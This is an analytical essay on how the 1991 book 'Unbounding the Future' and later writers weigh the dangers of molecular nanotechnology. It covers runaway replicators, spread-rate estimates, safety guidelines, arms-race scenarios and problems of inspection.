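# The dangers of nanotechnology in "Unbounding the Future" (1991)

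## The book and how it sorts the dangers

*Unbounding the Future: the Nanotechnology Revolution* (1991) is a popular book about a manufacturing technology that did not exist when it was published and still does not. Eric Drexler and Chris Peterson wrote it with Gayle Pergamit, and William Morrow published it in New York in September 1991. They used "nanotechnology" to mean machines the size of large molecules that build products by putting other molecules exactly where a design calls for them. Today the word is often used more broadly, to include powders, coatings and chip features. Most of the book describes what such machines might do for industry, medicine and the environment. Chapters 11 to 13 cover what might go wrong.

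Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, had brought the idea to general readers five years earlier in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In his preface to the 1991 book, he says that he leans towards abstraction and would never have written such a book alone, and he credits his coauthors with its human side. Peterson, then his wife, had studied chemistry at MIT and worked as a semiconductor engineer. Pergamit was Peterson's partner in writing and in a small business, according to Tech Insider's *Biography* (1997) of Peterson; the two later wrote *Leaping the Abyss*, a book on group problem-solving. The Kirkus review of *Unbounding the Future* also names Peterson and Pergamit as collaborators on *Engines of Creation*. All three hold the copyright to the 1991 book, and neither the title page nor the preface divides the chapters among them, so its arguments belong to all three.

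Drexler and Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, in 1986. Stewart Brand, who edited the *Whole Earth Catalog* and sat on the institute's board of advisers, explains in the book's foreword that they wanted a forum for debating the hazards of nanotechnology before it arrived. In its own history, the institute counts the book among its efforts to promote the vision of *Engines of Creation*. The book is therefore the work of advocates, who expected the technology, wanted it, and wanted the public to worry about the right parts of it. Publishers Weekly, in its review *Unbounding the Future* (1991), dismissed the book as a "premature sequel", two-thirds of it scenarios. That complaint matters because a scenario can make a claim vivid without giving any evidence for it.

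### How a molecular factory would work

Chemists make molecules in bulk by stirring trillions of them together, choosing the temperature and solvent, and relying on random collisions to form enough of the right bonds. In molecular manufacturing, a tiny machine would instead carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece and hold it there until a bond forms.

The glossary of "Unbounding the Future" defines an assembler as a general-purpose device that guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules, and a replicator as a system that can build copies of itself when it has raw materials and energy. People easily confuse the two. In chapter 12, the book criticizes newcomers for lumping all molecular devices together and imagining a single machine that computes, travels, builds anything and copies itself. But a programmable arm that can build almost anything cannot copy itself without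 the instructions, power and parts for that job.

The book's main illustration, in chapter 6, is an invented company called Desert Rose Industries. Carl and Maria Santos run it in the New Mexico desert from a building about the size of a four-bedroom house, with an output of furniture, computers and toys worthy of an industrial giant. The main room holds twelve "ponds", vats that range in size from a kitchen sink to a small swimming pool. One morning, after an earthquake, the Red Cross orders emergency shelters for ten thousand people. Carl checks the design file, and his desktop computer sends the instructions to millions of molecular-scale computers in the ponds. Pumps pour in a mix of prefabricated parts, mostly strong fibres but also microscopic motors, computers and struts. Block-assemblers, machines with several jointed arms, float in the same mix. They grip their neighbours to form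 a framework that runs through the liquid, then pull out the parts they need and snap them together. Each joins a few thousand parts and finishes its share of the tent within seconds. By three in the afternoon the plant has shipped three thousand tents.

Nothing in the ponds copies itself, but the plant can still grow. Carl can use one pond to put together a new cabinet of specialised machines, he can make big vats inside medium-sized ones, and the couple could double their capacity in a few days. Read strictly, the glossary's definition of a replicator nearly covers the whole factory, including the piping. The book's safety argument requires only that no small, separate object in the building can multiply by itself.

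*Unbounding the Future* also concedes that building such a factory might involve replicators. Someone with no molecular equipment could build one replicator, let it multiply in a bath of special chemicals, use the copies to make specialised machines, and then discard the replicators. The design in chapter 6, which comes from a 1988 Stanford course, is smaller than a bacterium and contains about a billion atoms. One arm handling a million atoms a second would need about 17 minutes to build a copy, but the design has more than one arm, and the book puts the full cycle at under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, forty doublings would take ten hours and turn one machine into 2^40, or roughly 1.1 trillion. The doubling stops when the chemicals run out. This speed would attract a manufacturer starting from nothing, but it is also why replicators frighten people.

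Nobody has built an assembler, and experts have long disagreed about whether anybody can. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued against Drexler in the early 2000s that assemblers were physically impossible, partly because an atom would stick to the tool that carried it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the question around 2015 and found no scientific consensus. A US National Academies committee had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them for prediction, and the Royal Society had seen no evidence that such machines were possible. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) has since set out a method in which the workpiece is the tip of a microscope's probe and the tools are single molecules on a flat silicon surface facing it. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in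 *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to build carbon structures at chosen sites on silicon. Future Timeline (2026) explains how they got round the sticking problem. The tool molecule carries two carbon atoms as part of its own structure, the pair bonds to the silicon, and the link to the tool breaks as the tool pulls away. A follow-up, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), compares tools that add atoms with tools that remove them and describes carbon and silicon structures that nobody had reported before. According to Biostasis' overview *Mechanosynthesis*, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist whom the book quotes on safety, is a coauthor of the main papers on this work, but the experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler. The book's warnings therefore remain conditional, because the accidents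 and weapons that depend on general assemblers can happen only if such assemblers can work. The 2026 results make that more plausible but do not prove it.

### Side effects, accidents and abuse

"Unbounding the Future" takes the technology as given and sorts its harms mainly by what people intended. A side effect is harm from a good use that works as planned, as when a cheap new product ruins the firm that made the old one. An accident is unintended harm from a spill, a breakdown or a mistake. Abuse is deliberate harm. The authors present this order in chapter 11, where they also say that accidents look manageable and that abuse is a far greater problem.

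The side effects are mostly economic, and *Unbounding the Future* predicts that people will get through them. Farming and industry, which by the book's figures still employed 31 percent of working Americans, would need fewer workers. The authors expect those workers to move into services, information and custom-made goods, as earlier generations did, and doubt that mass unemployment would follow. Cheap equipment would let garage-sized firms compete with industrial giants and hire away their staff. Investors would find they had put money in the wrong places, as they did with Houston property when the oil business turned down, and faster change would keep people from planning as far ahead. Pension systems would have to support people who live much longer than planners assumed, though the authors think a much richer world could easily provide the benefits. Trade is a harder problem, because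 a country that can make everything it needs at home has little reason to fear sanctions, and export restrictions would do little to slow its military build-up. The authors worry that molecular manufacturing would weaken the "glue" between nations just when they need it for arms control. This side effect of peaceful use would make abuse harder to prevent, so the categories are less separate than the chapter plan suggests.

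The authors begin chapter 12 with a question about each of the other two kinds of harm. On peaceful use, they ask whether fallible people of goodwill, going about normal human business, can use nanotechnology in a way that lowers the risk and harm to others, and they answer "a clear yes". On aggressive and military use, they ask whether we can somehow keep the peace, and they answer "an apprehensive maybe".

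The question about peace is more demanding than the one about goodwill. The answer on goodwill is yes if homes, factories and hospitals full of molecular machines are safer than the ones people had in 1991. "Unbounding the Future" cites the longer lives of people in richer countries, despite cars and pollution, which it takes as a sign that people mostly choose technologies that reduce their personal risks. The question about peace has no such baseline, so a single nanotechnological war would make the answer no, even if household poisonings fell. This difference in framing partly explains why the book answers the first question confidently and the second nervously. The rest of the gap reflects a difference between the problems themselves, because attackers can study a safety improvement and look for a way around it, which engineers don't have to contend with when they are only preventing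 accidents.

"Unbounding the Future" sorts the dangers because people have limited concern and energy for long-term problems and can waste them on dangers that are trivial or illusory. Chapter 12 is meant partly to direct attention to problems that must be solved but might not be, which are not necessarily those that would do the most harm. Accidents could be very bad, but the authors are confident that they will get the attention they deserve and that this will be enough. They assume that most people look after their own safety and that courts, journalists and regulators now give a hearing to anyone who raises an alarm about a new technology. They don't have the same confidence about abuse, and they propose that anyone weighing a policy first ask how it would affect the long-term likelihood of serious abuse.

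This seems a sensible way to ration worry, up to a point, but the forecast about accidents depends on people continuing to worry about them. *Unbounding the Future* makes its optimism conditional on "normal care" and continued vigilance, and readers who conclude that accidents are the solved half of the problem have less reason to provide either. The argument works best as advice to the few people who think about world safety for a living, while the managers and inspectors who will run the factories still need to worry about accidents.

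### A leak from a military laboratory

Accident and abuse are hardest to tell apart when a dangerous project goes wrong. Suppose a military laboratory builds a replicator as a weapon, means to keep it locked up, and loses control of it. The release is an accident in the ordinary sense, because nobody intended it. But the laboratory was not using the technology peacefully, and the authors' clear yes covers only peaceful uses.

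Chapter 12 of "Unbounding the Future" argues that any effort to build a replicator that could run wild should count as an abuse of nanotechnology. It compares this to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on a safety catch. People may call the explosion an accident, but the fault lies in having installed the dynamite. On this view, a laboratory commits the abuse when it starts work on such a replicator, whether or not its locks later fail.

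Classifying such projects as abuse has a practical benefit, because it implies that governments should stop them and not merely ask for thicker walls. But if building the machine counts as abuse, hardly any catastrophic accidents are left in the accident category, and the claim that abuse is the chief danger becomes partly true by definition. The leak would kill the same people under either classification, and preventing it might be a job for safety engineers as much as for diplomats.

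"Unbounding the Future" itself gives reasons not to dismiss this case as far-fetched. It says that the incentive to build an omnivorous runaway replicator is negligible, even for armed forces, but later in chapter 12 it lists programmable "germs" for germ warfare, some of them replicating, among the developments that could bring war. It also proposes sealed laboratories, from which only information can leave, where a researcher could build anything, including something deliberately dangerous. Building a replicator in one of these laboratories would be permitted research under that proposal and an abuse under the dynamite rule, and if the replicator escaped, most people would call it an accident. The damage would then depend on the replicator's design, above all on whether it could find fuel outside its container, and not on its builders' motives.

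## Accidents and runaway replicators

Most accidents in a world of molecular machines would not involve replicators. People would still spill things, swallow things and design things badly. Chapter 12 of *Unbounding the Future* discusses these accidents first and argues that they would become smaller and rarer than those of 1991, because better control of matter usually means greater safety and richer people spend some of their wealth on being safe.

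The main example in "Unbounding the Future" is an oil spill. The book considers what people with molecular manufacturing could do about this familiar hazard, rather than guessing how some future machine might fail. They could clean the shore with tiny machines that separate oil from sand and strip it from birds' feathers and the feathery legs of barnacles. They could also catch the oil at sea, because cheap production would let them stockpile cleanup equipment along every major shipping route, with helicopters to deliver it. A tanker with a seamless hull, made of several layers of fibre tougher than steel, could hit rocks at highway speed without spilling anything. Nobody would even have to ship crude oil, since small refineries could turn it into clean fuel at the wellhead and cheap tunnelling machines could bury the pipelines deep underground.

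Any one of these steps would shrink the problem, and "Unbounding the Future" infers that nanotechnology can probably do as much for industrial accidents in general. The example shows that some accidents happen because the safer option costs too much, but price is not the only obstacle. Shipbuilders knew how to make double hulls before the single-hulled Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, yet Congress had to pass a law the next year to require them on new tankers in US waters. The book allows for this by counting public debate, product testing and regulation as part of the process.

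A bigger weakness of the oil example is that it deals with a hazard of the old technology and leaves open what people would do about a spill of the cleaning machines. "Unbounding the Future" partly fills this gap with cases from homes, factories and hospitals. Devices that can tell a cockroach from a ladybird would replace household poisons, and equipment that transforms molecules a few at a time would replace big pressurised tanks. Better sensors would reveal the harm from a medical treatment after it had damaged only a few cells. These are design goals, though reasonable ones if the technology works at all.

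The appeal to history also has a limit. Longer lives in rich countries are some evidence that people choose well among technologies whose accidents kill one person, or a few thousand, at a time, but they are weak evidence about an accident that has never happened and could happen only once.

### From a grain of rice to 20,000 tonnes

*Unbounding the Future* uses the term "extraordinary accidents" for accidents with runaway self-replicating machines. It imagines a device the size of a bacterium, but tougher and able to eat a wide range of organic material. The device might blow about like pollen and multiply until it had destroyed the biosphere as we know it.

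At the pace of the replicator in chapter 6, forty doublings in ten hours would turn one machine into about a trillion. If each machine's billion atoms were all carbon, it would weigh about 2 × 10^-14 grams, and the trillion together would weigh about 20 milligrams, roughly as much as a grain of rice. Forty more doublings would bring the total to over 20,000 tonnes in another ten hours. Six or seven hours later, the machines would weigh as much as all the carbon in living things.

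No factory vat could hold enough raw material for that second stage. Making 20,000 tonnes of machines takes at least 20,000 tonnes of material, plus the energy to rearrange it. A tank holding one tonne of the right chemicals would run out after about 65 doublings, or a little over 16 hours, and growth would stop there even if every shut-off switch failed. Faster copying would only empty the tank sooner. Any further growth would depend on what the machines could consume outside it.

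### Why a runaway need not happen

*Unbounding the Future* holds that "with a little care" people can avoid extraordinary accidents completely. It argues against what it calls the "Star Trek scenario", after a television episode about runaway "nanites". In this scenario, engineers work hard to build a tiny, hardy, omnivorous replicator and rely on a few safeguards, perhaps a clock that shuts it off. Then a clock fails, or one machine builds a copy with a faulty clock, and the copies spread. The book compares this project to wiring a house with dynamite, and argues mostly that nobody needs to build such a replicator.

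Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, gave the economic reason. Bacteria need elaborate enzymes to make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds for themselves. That ability is worth almost any drawback in a hostile world, but it wastes time and energy in a factory that supplies every part, so a simpler and more rigid machine does better there.

Manufacturers could also do without replicators entirely, as the fictional Desert Rose Industries does. If they did use some, "Unbounding the Future" predicts that the machines would need specific fuels, as cars do. A car that foraged in the forest would be harder to design, more expensive to build and more likely to break down than one that runs on petrol. The book therefore proposes that no replicator should be able to run on "an abundant natural compound". A replicator that followed this rule could not live in the wild,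 just as a car could not refuel itself from tree sap.

An accidental fault can make a machine stop, crash or explode, but it doesn't give the machine a digestive system. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), medical nanorobot researcher Robert Freitas and Merkle quote a list of what gray goo would need, drawn up by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group. Gray goo would have to move about, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprints and computer, break down whatever chemicals it met, and build copies from the results, all in one small package. An industrial replicator that sat in a tank and absorbed prepared chemicals would lack several of these abilities, and no single fault would supply them.

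All this supports the claim that a runaway replicator will not arise by chance, but it doesn't show that nobody can build one. "Unbounding the Future" accepts that someone could perhaps build a do-it-all nanomachine with enough effort.

The claim about incentives is the weakest part. People already clean up spilled oil with bacteria, which are replicators that feed outdoors on a natural compound. Freitas and Merkle cite a US Environmental Protection Agency finding, after field tests in 1988, that such bacteria cleaned up oil at about one-fifth the cost of earlier methods. Their diet is far too narrow for them to threaten the biosphere, but an engineer who had to clean a long coastline might well want machines that multiplied on site. "Unbounding the Future" proposes that factories build the cleaning machines and crews spread them, which is safer but gives up that saving. So somebody would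 probably have to enforce the fuel rule.

The rule's wording might also permit replicators that consume abundant synthetic materials, since these are hardly natural. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, suggests that the highest near-term risk could come from simple replicators that consume one uniform, energy-rich material. His classic example is tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, because vehicles would carry the machines from road to road. Another is polyester. A better rule would forbid any fuel that is plentiful outside the factory.

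Evolution raises a different difficulty, because it produces complex abilities without a designer. Bacteria got theirs through mutation and selection, and a machine that made occasional copying errors might begin to evolve the same way. Chapter 12 mentions a defective copy only as one way the clock could fail. Drexler's earlier book dealt with mutation more directly.

### Gray goo in 1986

Chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* named the threat of runaway replicators "gray goo". Drexler imagined "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, which would crowd out real plants, and omnivorous "bacteria" that could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The machines need not be grey or gooey, but he used the term to emphasize that replicators able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass. He wrote that a simple laboratory accident could cause this, and that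 "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

The same book proposed safeguards. A counter in each replicator could stop it after a set number of copies. The machine could depend on a synthetic "vitamin", a compound not found in nature, so that it would stop multiplying away from its supply. Designers could also make its instructions resistant to mutation. Drexler thought harmless replicators would be easy to make and regarded theft as the harder problem, because a thief could use a machine with a counter to build another without one.

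The fuel rule of 1991 is therefore close to the vitamin idea of 1986, and the two books differ mostly in emphasis. The earlier book describes the catastrophe first and then offers precautions, while the later one stresses how peculiar a project it would take to cause one. The one real difference is the factory. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* recounts how Drexler and others came to see microscopic replicating assemblers as far from the most efficient way to manufacture. Once a factory can expand without them, there is much less reason to build them.

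The institute later turned the safeguards into guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce and helped to draft. Under the guidelines, no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers should make it depend on an artificial fuel or vitamin, or on instructions broadcast from outside, so that it would be unable to function when the signal stopped. They should also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error makes all of it meaningless. Encryption partly answers the worry about evolution, because selection needs offspring that are slightly different and still work. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious".

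### How fast one could spread

Freitas also asked what would happen if someone built an omnivorous replicator anyway. His smallest plausible design has about 70 million atoms, less than a tenth of the number in the 1991 machine, and copies itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes. If growth is exponential, the time to get from a starting mass m to a final mass M is

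t = τ ln(M/m),

where τ is the copying time. Freitas starts with one machine of 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms and ends with 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms, about as much as the carbon in the biosphere would allow. The answer is some 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Wind speed would limit how quickly a single leak could spread. Machines drifting at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced ones. An accident would usually have one starting point, so this limit protects much better against accidents than against attacks. Shortages of raw materials would also slow the machines. In the designs Freitas examined, sulphur is so scarce in the environment relative to the machines' needs that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

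Waste heat is the limit he stresses most. He assumes the machines would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built, and that nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he puts near the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would warm the planet more and be detected sooner.

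Heat limits how fast the machines can grow unnoticed, but it doesn't limit the damage they can do. A swarm hot enough to boil water would spoil its own food supply, but the living things in its path would be dead by then. The heat is a useful warning only if someone is watching for it and has a defence ready. The 20-month figure also depends on the machines being inefficient. Drexler considered 0.1 megajoules per kilogram possible in theory, though Freitas knew of no design that would achieve it. At that level, the machines could complete the final doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water around them.

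One of Freitas's own cases, airborne replicators that run on air and sunlight, would leave very little time to respond. They would be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. If they were already well dispersed, they could go from covering 1 percent of the sky, about what solar instruments could detect, to covering all of it in three and a half hours. He expects sensitive dust monitors to detect them earlier, but someone would first have to develop and install those monitors.

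Freitas agrees with the 1991 book about accidents. He thinks omnivorous replicators would take a long and deliberate effort to build and are "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". But he makes an exception for experiments that aim to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps with genetic algorithms, which vary designs and keep the ones that do best. The experimenters would want unplanned abilities to appear, which the book says doesn't happen in machinery. Freitas therefore called for an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators, but exempted software simulations.

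### Whether self-replication is the thing to watch

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that factories could multiply their output without free-standing replicators, and that the machinery need not move about, use natural resources or mutate. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) describes a desktop factory in which fixed machines join small parts into larger ones. A machine removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket.

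*Unbounding the Future* stated that molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines. Thirteen years later, the Institute of Physics presented this as an admission when it announced the 2004 paper in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) calls the gray goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" but concedes that physical law does not forbid it. He says he included it in 1986 because he feared that people would embrace the benefits and ignore the dangers. With hindsight, he would have chosen a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He had a motive to play down the danger, since the gray goo image had discouraged many scientists from taking his proposal seriously. But the engineering argument doesn't depend on his motives, and the 2004 paper calls for a ban on anything resembling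 a dangerous replicator.

A ban needs a test for which machines are dangerous. In chapter 12, Merkle argues for regulating self-replication in particular and says that devices without it "pose no extraordinary problems". Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* disputes this with two imaginary desktop factories that can make the same range of products. One takes in canisters of acetylene, turns it into tiny blocks and assembles them into products. The other takes in cassettes of ready-made blocks and only does the assembly, perhaps a tenth of the work. The simpler factory could fairly easily copy itself, because it only has to assemble blocks and could itself be made of them. The acetylene factory would need perhaps a hundred times as much machinery to copy itself, yet it can build the simpler one, and a hostile government that wanted the full technology would learn far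 more from it. The post concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of either accidents or abuse.

The example is persuasive about abuse but goes too far about accidents, because machines that cannot copy themselves, singly or together, cannot run away. The simpler factory is harmless in this respect because it needs block cassettes, which do not occur in nature. A version that could use wood instead would lack this safeguard. An inspector worried about accidents should therefore look for machines that can both copy themselves and use raw materials found outside the factory. Merkle's later position is close to this. He and Freitas accept replicators whose design keeps them from surviving mutation or competing with living things for resources, and they want the law to prohibit the rest.

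## Deliberate abuse, arms races and concentrated power

A rule against replicators that can live in the wild protects people only if engineers follow it. Chapter 12 of *Unbounding the Future* considers people who would break such rules on purpose. It calls abuse the chief danger of nanotechnology, because an attacker can also use every capability the book promises for peaceful purposes. A factory that cheaply makes tanker hulls tougher than steel can make missile casings too. The book quotes Lester Milbrath, a professor of sociology and political science, who thought that containing this danger would take far more political control than most nations know how to exercise.

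"Unbounding the Future" describes the weapons only in general terms and names two developments that could bring war. The first is that a country could go from a working prototype to mass production in days. Setting up production of a new missile normally takes years, which gives rivals time to notice, protest, negotiate or arm themselves. The second is programmable "germs" for germ warfare.

In a war between strong states, the speed of building weapons looks like a more serious problem than a germ that would kill only people with certain DNA. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), doubted that such a germ would be of much military use. It would endanger its makers, an opponent could probably defend against it easily, and it would do nothing to an enemy whose war machine ran without people. In his view, killing is easy, but killing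 a numerous and well-armed enemy with impunity is hard, and requires large numbers of good weapons before the other side has them. A germ might still suit somebody who wanted only to kill, so the danger depends partly on who the abuser is.

### Terrorists and governments

*Unbounding the Future* treats governments as a greater worry than terrorists. Chapter 12 points out that governments, not small groups, attacked Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Kurds in Iraq, and it says terrorism "is not an immediate concern". By 1991, nuclear weapons and nerve gas had existed for decades, and nerve gas was not difficult to make, yet no terrorists had obliterated a city with either or even made a credible threat to do so. The book concludes that nanoterrorism should not be a primary concern as long as nanotechnology remains harder than the chemistry of nerve gas.

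"Unbounding the Future" inferred from decades of restraint that small groups were unlikely to use weapons such as nerve gas, but that restraint ended within four years. In June 1994 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 its members punctured bags of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The book's narrower claim, that no terrorists had "obliterated" a city, remained true. The Tokyo attack also supports the book's conclusion in another way. Aum had money and trained chemists, but its sarin was impure and its means of spreading it were crude. If nerve gas was that hard to use well, a group like Aum would have found molecular weapons even harder.

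"Unbounding the Future" also predicts that abuse will become visible long before it is devastating, since causes produce letter bombs before they produce car bombs. The sarin attack in Matsumoto was a warning of this kind, nine months before the one in Tokyo. But a warning gives people time to respond only if somebody interprets it correctly, and the police spent much of those nine months suspecting an innocent resident whose wife was among the victims.

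After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Drexler wrote in *Nanotechnology* (2001), a letter to members of the Foresight Institute, that events had confirmed the institute's concern about abuse. He concluded that development should go faster, because as the world's general technology improved, a project to build assemblers would become smaller and easier to hide. He also conceded that the institute's safety guidelines "primarily address accidents" and that work on blocking deliberate abuse had yet to begin in earnest, ten years after he and his coauthors had called it the greater danger. The letter was an appeal for donations, which gave him a reason to stress urgency, but his point about concealment is fair. However, faster development also leaves less time to prepare defences, and the 1991 authors wanted regulation in order to gain that time.

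### Two ways the first assemblers could arrive

"Unbounding the Future" relies on stories to discuss conflict between governments. Chapter 13 has scenarios of uncritical enthusiasm and attempted suppression, plus two in which several rich democracies develop assemblers at about the same time. One of those two leads to an arms race and the other to a fairly stable peace.

In the arms race scenario, the end of the Cold War has loosened the alliances that fear of Soviet power held together, and trade disputes have soured relations between Japan, Europe and the United States. Japan has invested more than the others in molecular engineering and builds the first assembler, in a government-funded laboratory to which it has invited no foreign researchers. It announces the result with pride but keeps its methods secret. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles,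 and the United States follows a year later with a project funded by the Department of Defense. This ends Japan's monopoly, but the French and Americans keep their methods secret too.

Japan's second-generation assemblers then make sensors and electronic devices, some of them useful even at a hundred dollars per molecule, and its engineers plan machines that could make the same devices for less than a trillionth of a dollar. The technology also promises to free Japan from dependence on foreign food, raw materials and politics, and investment soars. Europe and the United States race to catch up, and all sides start military programmes, some public and some secret. Strategists play war games and are shaken by the results, because the more they look, the more ways they find for a technologically superior power to strike first, safely, against all its opponents. They can imagine defences, but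 none that would be ready in time.

Nobody in this story particularly wants a war, and the great powers have been allies for years. But military planners have to prepare for what a rival could do, whatever it intends, and secrecy forces them to guess. Nanotechnology therefore matures as weaponry for preemptive use. Negotiators are racing weapons developers, with neither clearly ahead, when the story breaks off.

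The cooperative scenario starts from the same science, but trade still ties the three economies together, and their governments have kept up military cooperation, partly to offset their trade disputes. Researchers publish their work on the first assemblers openly and compete to impress colleagues abroad, so it makes little difference who builds them first. The armed forces set up classified programmes, but secrecy slows communication, and their researchers fall behind colleagues who share information freely. The politicians who take nanotechnology most seriously also see the least reason for conflict, because they expect it to relieve poverty and pollution without taking anything from anyone.

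Joint projects then also serve as what the book calls "mutual inspection", since people who work in each other's laboratories can see what is happening there. The industrial democracies together hold a decisive lead. They strengthen the export controls they developed for nuclear and missile technology during the Cold War, and use them to keep critical technology from the remaining dictators.

The two stories differ at the start in how well the democracies get on and whether the first laboratory publishes. In both, the technology is the same, several powers can develop it, and armed forces take an interest in it. "Unbounding the Future" therefore places the important decisions years before the first assembler, in trade policy and the ordinary habits of research. This is useful advice for governments that want to prepare, because they can change both without knowing how an assembler will work.

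The contrast between the two stories is a little too neat. If a superior power could safely strike first in one, it could do so in the other, and *Unbounding the Future* never explains what happened to that ability. The book relies on good relations to keep anyone from using the advantage, but the military planners it describes look at capabilities and disregard intentions. It also assumes that open research advances faster than secret research. That is often true, but the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret, ahead of everyone else, by spending a great deal of money and using physics that others had already published.

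### A head start of one hour

Gubrud gives a more exact account of why a first strike might tempt even a cautious government. Suppose two rivals have manufacturing systems that double in time τ, and one begins its military build-up earlier by a time d. Until raw materials run short, the early starter's advantage in numbers is

2^(d/τ).

With the 15-minute doubling time that Gubrud considers possible, a side that starts 15 minutes late is at a two-to-one disadvantage, and one that starts an hour late is at a 16-to-one disadvantage. He thinks even a few-to-one imbalance might be enough for a preemptive attack to be sure of success. The advantage is temporary, because the late starter can catch up once the leader begins to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. A government that is ahead therefore has a reason to attack before the gap closes.

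The advantage of a head start in an arms race depends on how quickly manufacturing capacity doubles. If it doubled every day, starting an hour early would give a lead of only 3 percent in capacity. Even without free-standing replicators, the fictional Desert Rose factory could double its capacity in a few days. If doubling took three days, a week's head start would give an advantage of about five to one. Keeping dangerous replicators out of factories would prevent runaway accidents and slow an arms race somewhat, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to start early.

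Gubrud also doubts that the military balance would be stable once countries had built the weapons. During the Cold War, missile submarines could hide in the ocean and retaliate, which made a first strike look futile. He expects huge numbers of tiny sensors to find anything as large as a submarine. Rival forces would mingle at sea and in orbit, and the closer together they were, the more an attacker would gain by hitting everything at once. He thinks nuclear weapons would still deter attacks for some time, partly because radiation damages very small machines. A country that fell behind might therefore build more nuclear weapons.

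### What inspectors could see

Gubrud thought inspection could do some good. The greatest threat in an arms race would be the sheer quantity of weapons, and a government can credibly promise not to build them, or the factories for them, if it lets its treaty partners monitor its territory. A weapon that exists only as a design and a few prototypes is much harder to find, and a country might need only days to go from there to mass production. Gubrud also expected countries to withdraw from a weak agreement in a serious crisis, so he agreed with the cooperative scenario that an agreement should be in place while relations are still good.

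About a quarter of a century after the 1991 book, Peterson returned to the question in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written with Miller and Duettmann. They still rank abuse above accidents, but write that current weapons monitoring would not detect the development of nanotechnology weapons. Nuclear weapons work involves large objects, some of which satellites can see, whereas inspectors looking for molecular weapons would have to check work in small laboratories, down to the level of molecules, on equipment that also has ordinary uses. Peterson and her co-authors consider this about as hard as finding hostile biotechnology, and point out that the illegal drug trade has survived decades of enforcement.

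This finding counts against satellite monitoring more than against the 1991 proposal, which relies on colleagues to notice secret work. A visiting chemist might well notice something odd in the laboratory where she works. When scientists normally publish their research, others can also notice when they stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, and he inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. But visiting scientists see only the laboratories they are invited to. After signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, the Soviet Union hid a huge weapons programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and Western governments learned its scale largely from defectors. Joint research would give governments some reason to trust one another, but it could not rule out a secret programme.

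Peterson and colleagues also explain how defensive planning could go wrong. Engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced molecular machines well before they can build them, so countries could design a shared defence in advance and agree to deploy it at the same moment. But one country might be able to build the machines first and use its lead to attack. Even if nobody wants a war, fear of that attack gives everyone a reason to move first. They see "no simple answer" to this, much like the strategists in the 1991 arms-race scenario, who could imagine defences but not ones that would be ready in time.

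### Cheap factories and political power

Avoiding war would not settle who controls whom. The prediction in chapter 11 that decentralised production would blunt sanctions and export restrictions is hard to reconcile with the export controls in the cooperative scenario, unless those controls come early. A dictator without assemblers may need foreign tools and knowledge, which the democracies can withhold, but once he has a factory that can build another factory, they have nothing left to deny him. Even early controls might fail, because the technology could leak or a country could develop it independently. Unbounding the Future notes in chapter 12 that countries have very seldom given one another the ability to build nuclear weapons or launch satellites, but that several had acquired both anyway.

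Mike Treder, a cofounder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, worried more about the loss of trade itself. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) argues that the fear of mutual destruction and nations' dependence on one another have prevented a third world war, and he expects molecular manufacturing to undermine both. He also fears that armed groups within countries could use it to stage coups or break nations apart. Trade has not always prevented war. Britain and Germany, for example, traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. Self-sufficiency might also remove some causes of war, such as competition for oil. Gubrud expects new disputes to replace them in the oceans, Antarctica and space, where cheap machines would make mining and construction practical before governments had agreed who owned what.

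Within a country, people who can make their own goods would have less to fear from an employer or a monopoly, but their government could still dominate them. A government controls people mainly through police, soldiers, laws and information, and cheap manufacturing would supply the police too. "Unbounding the Future" accepts this in chapter 12, which says that surveillance equipment will become less expensive and that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched". The book calls for citizens to limit surveillance, but gives the subject only one short paragraph.

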